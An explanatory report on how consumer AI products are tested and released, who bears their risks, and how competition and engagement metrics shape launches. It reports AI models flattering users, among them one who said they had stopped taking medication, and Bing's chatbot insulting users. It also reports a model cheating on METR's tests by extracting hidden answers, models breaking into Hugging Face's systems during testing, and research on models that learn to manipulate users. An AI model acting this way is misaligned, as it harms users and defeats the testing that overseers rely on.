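# Release practices and disclosure of risks for consumer AI products

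## What does releasing a consumer AI product involve, and who can end up bearing its risks?

A consumer AI product is an AI system that a company offers directly to the public, such as a chatbot, an image tool or a personal agent that carries out online tasks for its user. The company decides when to release it, how fast it spreads, and what people must agree to before using it. Those decisions also help determine who bears the harm if something goes wrong. Sometimes the company does, but often it is the user or someone who has never used the product.

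A consumer AI product is built around a model, a trained program that takes in text, images or sound and produces a response. The product adds a screen to type into, standing instructions, filters, perhaps a memory of earlier conversations, a price and a contract. When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, OpenAI (2022) explained that it had built the chatbot by further training a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. Several companies can build products on the same model. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI already let other firms connect their software to its models through an interface called an API. One of those firms was Replika, whose app lets people create an AI friend.

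The distinction matters for safety because tests of the model alone can miss what the product does. For example, OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made the model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests.

### From research preview to mass product

According to a Forbes report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's leaders shelved ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised tools, then changed their minds in November. They released it as a free "research preview". In the launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, sometimes followed harmful instructions, and had a content filter that would miss things. The company also asked the public to report problems it did not yet know of, and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits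 for useful reports.

Nobody at the company seems to have expected so many users. According to a press account that Willison reproduced, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, and the highest bet in an office pool was 100,000 users in the first week. The product reached a million users within five days and, according to the business news outlet Capital Brief, 100 million within two months.

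OpenAI hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and did so about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). In September 2026 the company announced 1.2 billion, which is probably an overcount of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in OpenAI's own 2025 research, according to which the company counted accounts and, for visitors who had not logged in, browser cookies, so one person could be counted several times. Even if the true number is much lower, ChatGPT began as an experiment that staff expected to draw 100,000 people and now has an audience thousands of times larger. Advertising helps pay for the free version.

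### The steps of a release

A release is the decision to make a model or feature available outside the company. The rollout is the order and speed in which users receive it. Pre-deployment testing is everything the company does before release to check capability, behaviour and safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full account of the sequence at that company. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the updated model flattered people.

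The process starts with training. Engineers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts shapes how the model behaves, so the company is already making choices about risk before testing begins.

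OpenAI then runs automated tests, which are fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. It uses the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Experienced staff also talk at length with each candidate model, in what they call "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests miss.

Safety tests can block a launch only over dangers that the company has decided should block one. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It measured invented facts and deception mainly to track progress, but after the April episode it promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. For its most advanced models, it checks for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the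 company attack the system to find weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. A company's safety framework is its written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards must be in place before release. A system card, or model card, is its published account of a model's tests, known risks and safeguards.

Next the company tests the candidate on the public in an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares how they rate answers, which answers they prefer side by side, and how much they use the product. These users are ordinary customers, so some exposure to risk begins before launch. The order of the steps can vary; for one ChatGPT update, staff reportedly did their vibe check after the A/B test. If the results look good, the company moves to general availability. It may do this all at once or through a staged release, which widens access in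 steps that each depend on the results of the previous one.

After that, staff monitor the product by reading feedback and watching usage. If something is wrong, they can rewrite the product's standing instructions within hours or restore the previous version, which took OpenAI about a day in April 2025. Monitoring can miss problems that staff aren't looking for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

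A product goes through some version of this process repeatedly. In the year after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. The company publishes system cards for big launches, but it admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It also admitted that it had given too little detail in its release notes about what had changed. A silent update changes a deployed system's behaviour without the company publicly tying the change to a named version and date. Someone who decided to trust a chatbot after trying it in March may be using a noticeably different one in May.

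### What each party can know and control

The developer, the company that trains the model, knows the most about it. It knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in tests, and it can see users' conversations with its own products. After releasing a new model in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate to be 560,000 people. Outsiders could not have produced that estimate because they lack access to the conversations. The developer can also do the most about a problem, since it can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model.

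A business that deploys someone else's model knows its own customers and can set age limits, write instructions or switch supplier, but it generally cannot retrain the model or see how the developer tested it. Replika, for example, used a model from OpenAI. In 2020 OpenAI staff grew worried about lonely and distressed people who depended on the app. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got back detailed, disturbing guidance. Replika knew more than OpenAI about the app's users but less about the model. Either company could end the arrangement, and they eventually parted ways. In many cases one company both develops and deploys a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) names Microsoft and Google as examples, and warns that responsibility gets lost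 where one firm's system plugs into another's.

Users know things that no company does, such as why they are asking and what they will do with the answer. They can check the answer, ignore it or stop using the product. But they cannot see the test results or the millions of other conversations that would show whether an odd reply is a fluke. Public documents provide only part of this information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and use and impact after release were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than consumer companies. One likely reason is that a corporate buyer can refuse to sign until it gets answers, which a person downloading an app cannot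 do.

A bystander is a person harmed by an AI product who did not use it or accept its terms, such as a woman whose face a stranger pastes into a fake nude image. Bystanders often learn of the risk only when they are harmed, and they have no settings they can change to protect themselves.

Insurers and the state are less directly involved. An insurer covers certain losses in exchange for a premium, and it can raise the premium, exclude AI from the policy or require precautions. It relies on what its customer tells it and on what past claims have cost, but past claims are a poor guide to a product that is new and keeps changing. The state can compel disclosure, ban a practice or make companies pay for injuries, and it bears some of the cost itself through hospitals, police and courts. But it learns about a product mostly from what companies report and from the cases injured people bring.

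### How risk shifts

A risk is shifted when it falls on someone other than the party best able to foresee or reduce it. Suppose a fault in a chatbot will cost its users $5 million in total, and the company could fix it before launch for $1 million. If the company must pay for the harm, it fixes the fault. If the users pay, the fix saves the company nothing except perhaps some bad publicity, so the company may well leave the fault in place. Economists call the users' $5 million an external cost because it falls on someone other than the company that could have prevented it.

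Ziosi and colleagues explain that general risk-management standards count transferring a risk to someone else as one way of dealing with it, while product-safety standards focus on reducing the risk, because a transfer does not by itself make anyone safer. The safety standards also rank the ways to reduce risk, with safer design first, then guards and protective devices, and last "information for use", meaning instructions and warnings. The small notice telling people that ChatGPT can make mistakes belongs in the last group. It helps only if people read it and can act on it.

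When a company launches a product before it knows the risks, those risks can shift to early users, who do part of the testing and bear any harm that results. OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being began in 2024, well over a year after the launch. OpenAI and MIT researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this leaves open whether heavy use made people unhappy or unhappy people used it more. A company can run such a study earlier, so its ignorance is partly a choice. Krueger, looking back on the Replika years, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

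Risk also shifts when a product spreads faster than anyone can detect the harm it does. A small trial can easily miss a rare problem. At the 0.07% rate mentioned earlier, the expected number of people showing such signs in a trial of 1,000 randomly chosen users is 0.7, and there is about an even chance that the trial contains none. Among 1.2 billion users, the same rate gives 840,000. OpenAI did not show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms, and some people would have them anyway, so the company would have to notice a small rise above an unknown normal level. If the rollout takes two days and the evidence takes months, nearly all users will have the product before anyone knows whether it is causing harm.

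Companies can also shift risk to users by contract. To use a product, people accept terms of use, which typically include a disclaimer stating that the company does not promise accuracy, safety or fitness for a purpose. Many also contain a liability cap, which limits how much a user can recover from the company. Such terms can leave the user to bear a loss even when the company knew of the danger and could have removed it at little cost. They work against product liability law, which holds makers responsible for injuries caused by defective products or missing warnings. Courts do not always enforce the terms, and bystanders have not agreed to them.

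Transferring risk is not always wrong. Insurance does it too, openly and for a price. People who used ChatGPT in December 2022 got something valuable for free, and OpenAI had described its main faults in the launch post. Some OpenAI staff defended Replika's access to the model on the ground that adults should be free to do what they want. Public use also reveals problems that laboratory testing would miss, and fixing them helps later users. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. But the people who benefit from a fix are not always the people who were hurt, and a company's need to learn from some real users does not justify releasing a product to everyone at the start.

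Users can reasonably be expected to manage some risks themselves. A programmer can run a chatbot's code on a spare machine before trusting it, and a student can look up a reference, probably with less effort than any company would need to check every answer in advance. It is hard to expect users to manage a fault they have no way of noticing. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Users could not have learned this from a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

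## How do launch dates and competition affect testing before release?

A company that delays a launch to keep testing bears the cost of the delay, mostly in lost sales, while much of the harm that the extra testing would prevent would fall on others. The company therefore has a reason to stop testing too early, even if its staff are careful and the tests work.

A company that pays for only part of the harm its product causes can stop testing much too early, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each week of delay costs the company $50 million. Testers find the most obvious faults first, so the first week of testing prevents $200 million of expected harm, the second $100 million, the third $60 million and the fourth $30 million. Counting everyone's gains and losses, three weeks of testing is best, since a fourth would cost more than the harm it prevented. Now suppose the company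 pays for 30% of any harm, through lawsuits, refunds and lost reputation. The first week of testing saves it $60 million, which is worth the delay, but the second saves it only $30 million, so the company launches after one week.

Launching two weeks early saves the company $100 million in delay costs but allows $160 million of harm. The company pays for $48 million of that harm and comes out $52 million ahead, while others bear the remaining $112 million. The third week of testing would save the company money only if it had to bear more than 83% of the harm.

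Competition widens the gap between how much a company tests and how much testing would be best for everyone. Suppose a rival is about to launch a similar product, and each week of delay also costs the company $20 million in lost customers, bringing the total to $70 million a week. That is more than the first week of testing saves the company, so it launches without testing. If the rival's product is about as good, the rival gains what the company loses when customers switch, and society loses nothing, so three weeks of testing is still best for everyone together. But even a company that paid for all the harm would now stop after two. The rival faces the same choice, so both may skip testing and end up with roughly the customers they would have had if both had tested. Each might be glad to wait if it could be sure the other would too.

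Testing also delays benefits that the company doesn't fully count. People who would have used the product go without it, and the price they would have paid, often nothing, doesn't measure their loss. If that uncounted loss is $20 million a week, delay costs society $70 million a week and two weeks of testing is best. If it is $60 million, the company's choice of one week is right. So companies' incentives alone don't prove that they test too little. Whether they do depends on whether the harm they leave out of their calculation outweighs the benefits they leave out, and both are hard to measure.

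### Waiting in order to learn

The example assumes that the company knows how much harm each week of testing will prevent. Usually nobody knows in advance how dangerous a new technology is, and finding out is one reason to wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a "disaster", in which the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses and some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that there won't be one.

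In the main version of the model, a sector should switch once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from switching. μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector then gets stuck. The square bracket is what a stuck sector loses, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the damage, δ, in excess of what the new technology produces. The growth rates g_O and g_N and the discount rate ρ turn those yearly amounts into a present value.

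A private firm makes the same calculation but replaces δ with only the damage it will bear itself. That makes the right side smaller, so the firm switches too soon.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. In one illustration, with a 20% chance of disaster and half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth lengthens the wait because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while most of its benefits lie so far ahead that a short delay sacrifices little.

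The conclusions depend on the assumptions that some adoption is irreversible and that damage grows with capability. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly only where damage exceeds the technology's benefits, and where damage is small, it is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few of them use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat the results with caution. Their model covers whole industries over decades, so it supports the general logic of waiting, but a company can't use it to decide how many weeks to test a chatbot.

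In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) disputes the assumption that people learn about harm by waiting. If harm appears only when people use a technology, they learn nothing about it until they start. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology brings benefits of 100 a year and has a 40% chance of also doing 300 of damage a year. The expected result of using it for one year is a loss of 20 (100 minus 120), but people then know whether it is harmful. If it is, they stop using it. If it isn't, they gain another 100 in the second year. The 60% chance of that gain adds 60, so the expected total over two years is a gain of 40 and the trial is worthwhile. If people cannot stop using the technology, the expected total is a loss of 40, and they should not have started at full scale.

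Gans finds that when adoption can't be reversed, optimists should hold back somewhat, while pessimists may have reason to try the technology on a small scale. Gans also expects laboratory tests to work least well for harms that depend on how people respond to a system over time, as many chatbot harms do. In the model, the chance of noticing harm rises in proportion to adoption, so only full adoption is sure to reveal it. This fits mass-market chatbots poorly, because one per cent of ChatGPT's users is already millions of people, enough to reveal many faults.

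### OpenAI's case for early release

OpenAI makes a practical version of the same argument under the name "iterative deployment". In 2019 it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that this caution dated from when the company expected AI to leap from toy problems to changing the world. It now expects steady progress, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Early release also gives society time to adapt. For example, a school that encounters a weak chatbot this year can change its exams before a strong one arrives.

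There is evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. After two years of selling access to GPT-3 and other models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI began limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, it saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Because this was a small, closely watched trial inside the company, it is better evidence for small trials than for launching to the public.

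Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, objected to the company's account of its history. Brundage believed that GPT-2 warranted caution at the time and that this caution was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. If so, the disagreement is about how large each step should be and how much a company should know before taking it.

How much a company learns about a harm from mass use depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot invents a museum's opening hours, the user loses an hour, soon finds out why and may report it. If a chatbot slowly talks someone into a delusion, that person will probably not report anything and may even rate the answers highly. In early 2025 OpenAI was still not looking for signs of distress, so it had learned less about that harm from mass use than it could have.

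Some harm also outlasts the product that caused it. A company can restore an older model in a day, but it can't recall a fake nude image that strangers have copied. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Other harms, such as help in making a biological weapon, are so severe that even one case would be too many to learn from. OpenAI accepts that some risks may be too great for ordinary release, and writes that it may then limit a model to trusted users or a controlled setting.

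Even when harm is visible, reversible and small, somebody at the company has to read the reports and act on them.

### The Bing launch of 2023

ChatGPT's success put pressure on other companies, as the rival does in the example. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) published an account of pressure inside Google and Meta to move faster, based on interviews with six current and former employees of the two companies. Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, about six weeks later.

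The fullest account of the AI race between Microsoft and Google is *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation from April 2023 republished by Communications Today. It draws on interviews with 15 current and former employees and on internal documents. In one email, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. The email dates from March, after the Bing launch, so it shows one executive's view of the race but doesn't prove why Microsoft launched when it did.

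At Google, two reviewers recommended blocking Bard. According to people familiar with the process, their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard went ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had added risks to the document. Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed the company to move "nimbly and thoughtfully". Both companies said they had limited the first release and built filters. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to train the model further before adding it to Bing.

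Within days of the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It insulted another reporter, Matt O'Brien, and compared him to Hitler and Stalin, according to GBH (2023). Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, that 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. The company blamed the strange replies mainly on sessions of 15 or more questions, which it said could confuse the model, and added that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". Soon afterwards, it limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day.

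So far this case supports iterative deployment, because the launch was a limited preview, the fault was obvious, most of the harm was slight, and Microsoft had a crude fix within weeks. But a user in India appears to have reported the same fault months earlier. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, which quoted hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing, running on earlier models, and that the company had been testing the feature in India since late 2020.

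If the complaint was genuine, users had already found the problem, but word of it had not reached anyone who would stop the launch. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". His claim is hard to accept for this fault, since a paid tester can also hold a long conversation and be rude to the chatbot. It is more plausible for faults that appear once in a million chats.

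### GPT-4o and the shrinking test period

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal, company leaders set the date, and staff compressed the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

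A member of OpenAI's testing team, however, told the reporters that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. Staff had held rehearsals beforehand and booked evaluators in several cities. They had also agreed with company leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if the new one showed anything alarming. This made a bad result easier to act on, since OpenAI could have kept the launch date. The company's spokesperson denied cutting corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. OpenAI also held back some features, including the new voice mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that the voice mode was waiting on further safety tests.

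GPT-4o received more testing than that single week. According to OpenAI's system card, outside red teamers had access to successive versions from early March, about ten weeks before launch. More days on the catastrophic-risk tests that staff had to rush probably would not have prevented the problems that ChatGPT users later had with flattery and with weak safeguards in long conversations, because those tests covered other dangers.

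A year later the Financial Times reported a much broader decline in testing. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with o3, which OpenAI was preparing to release in April 2025. People involved blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* argued that more powerful models called for more caution. Windows Central cites a person who said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. A week-long test might well have missed them.

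OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is finished. OpenAI maintained that these were nearly identical to the final models. The *o3-mini system card*, for instance, discloses that OpenAI ran some tests on a near-final checkpoint and judged the results still valid after small further changes.

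The Financial Times's comparison between six months and a few days is probably not like for like. It may have compared the length of a whole testing programme with the time that some individual testers got. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen gathered the published access periods with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch but did not state how long they had access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked on o3 for about three weeks.

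The GPT-4o case shows fairly clearly that the launch date was set first and the test schedule had to fit it. But these accounts don't prove that less testing time led to more harm, because none of them compares similar products that had longer and shorter tests. A week of automated tests in 2025 may have covered more than a month of manual work did in 2022, and anonymous staff who talk to reporters may be unusually unhappy.

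### How long testers get now

The list that miclchen compiled runs to April 2026. The table gives some of the testing periods for outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks |
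| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations, but none in the table reached that. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Companies often don't publish a figure, so the cases in the table may not be typical, but they are consistent with Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), in which some testers reported getting days where they used to get weeks.

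Testers face other limits besides time. They told Axios that they often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. Computing costs are rising. Many models now score so high on the standard cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish them, and harder tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp, said a realistic test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Meanwhile, developers are speeding up. OpenAI estimated in September that its AI agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work, according to Fortune (2026).

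Models have also become harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with good access, including to a version without safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. METR tries to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. METR considered neither figure robust, and an extra fortnight of testing might not have helped much. METR instead relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

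Outside testers also depend on the companies they test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." METR's staff worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve their post about the evaluation. They changed none of their conclusions at OpenAI's request, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. They advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

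Some evaluators now think the weeks before launch are the wrong time to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during pre-release safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, and that outsiders need to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Earlier testing would also ease the conflict over launch dates, because a fault found during training causes less delay than one found a week before an announced launch.

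OpenAI has moved some tests earlier. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes an alignment evaluation, a check for unwanted behaviour by the model, that can block even internal use. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Under one of them, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but considered them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo warned in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo's team might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

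## How does the pursuit of users affect what is rolled out, and to whom?

Competition for users affects which version of a product a company releases, as well as when. A company with several versions ready often picks the one that people like best and come back to most. This is usually sensible, but it goes wrong when the quality people like in a version also harms some of them, as seems to have happened with ChatGPT in 2025.

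### How growth measures enter the decision

OpenAI began tracking its users more closely in early 2023. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues didn't see why this mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for evaluating updates.

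Users' reactions also shape the model during training. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reprints a Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers to the same question and recorded which they preferred. Engineers then trained the model to write the kind of answer that people picked. Early versions that relied heavily on this training did little better on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one in LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers, it did far better than expected. Some staff warned that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe. Others saw what one person called a "'wow' bump" in daily user numbers.

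For years, usage seemed a fair measure of quality. *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* cites an employee who said that every big upgrade used to bring a surge in usage because people easily found ways to get useful answers. The LM Arena result shows that people may also prefer a model that is hardly more capable.

The default setting then determines who gets the chosen version. Most people use whichever model the app opens with, and free users may have no other choice. GPT-4o was the default from May 2024 to August 2025. Later, only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day during that period. Price and newer models explain part of that drop, so it doesn't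 measure the effect of the default alone. But a fault in the default model reaches hundreds of millions of people who never chose it.

### What the measures miss

A/B tests are much better at detecting small changes in common behaviour than changes in rare harms. In an invented example, an update raises the share of users who return the next day from 50% to 51%, and the share who show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week from 0.07% to 0.10%. If the company gives each version to 40,000 people, it should expect 28 people to show signs of crisis with the old version and 40 with the new one. By the usual statistical standard, the test has about a four in five chance of detecting the rise in returning users, but only about a one in three chance of detecting the rise in crises.

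The company would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in crises. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could have run a test that large. But a larger test helps only if someone counts the crises, and OpenAI was not looking for them at that time.

Other harms take time to appear. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood than the others and found the conversations more helpful. But they rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the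 neutral group. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the sycophancy caused the difference. The effect was small, and people spent no less time with others.

In a separate experiment by the same researchers, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that measured only how people felt after each conversation would also have chosen it, even after three weeks of testing.

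People may also give high ratings to answers that put them at risk. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for answers that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that someone was persecuting them. The most common severe problem appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a correlation, and the researchers could usually judge only the potential for harm. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, and a thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not reflect that regret.

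Chatbots that users rate higher don't always get used more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot at 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one at 4.47, but exchanged about as many messages with each. A company that trains on ratings may therefore make its chatbot less candid even when a candid one would have been used just as much.

Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, researchers had warned about training models on user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on simulated user feedback could develop harmful behaviour targeted at some users. The researchers used a simple combination of existing techniques, and expected that any AI company could do the same.

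### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began to receive puzzling emails. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. Late that month, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that staff called GG, while engineers worked on its successor.

OpenAI built many candidates for an update to ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. According to the company, the update changed the chatbot's memory, used fresher data and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A candidate called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

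HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that it had not explicitly listed sycophancy as something for them to check.

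OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its written rules for the model prohibited flattery and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied test users against the impressions of a few experienced staff. It launched HH because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, such as ChatGPT's claim that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying example, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth. Late on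 Sunday 27 April, staff changed the chatbot's standing instructions, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked good alone but worked badly together. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed. According to the Times investigation, staff concluded that they had given too much weight to the conversations users liked.

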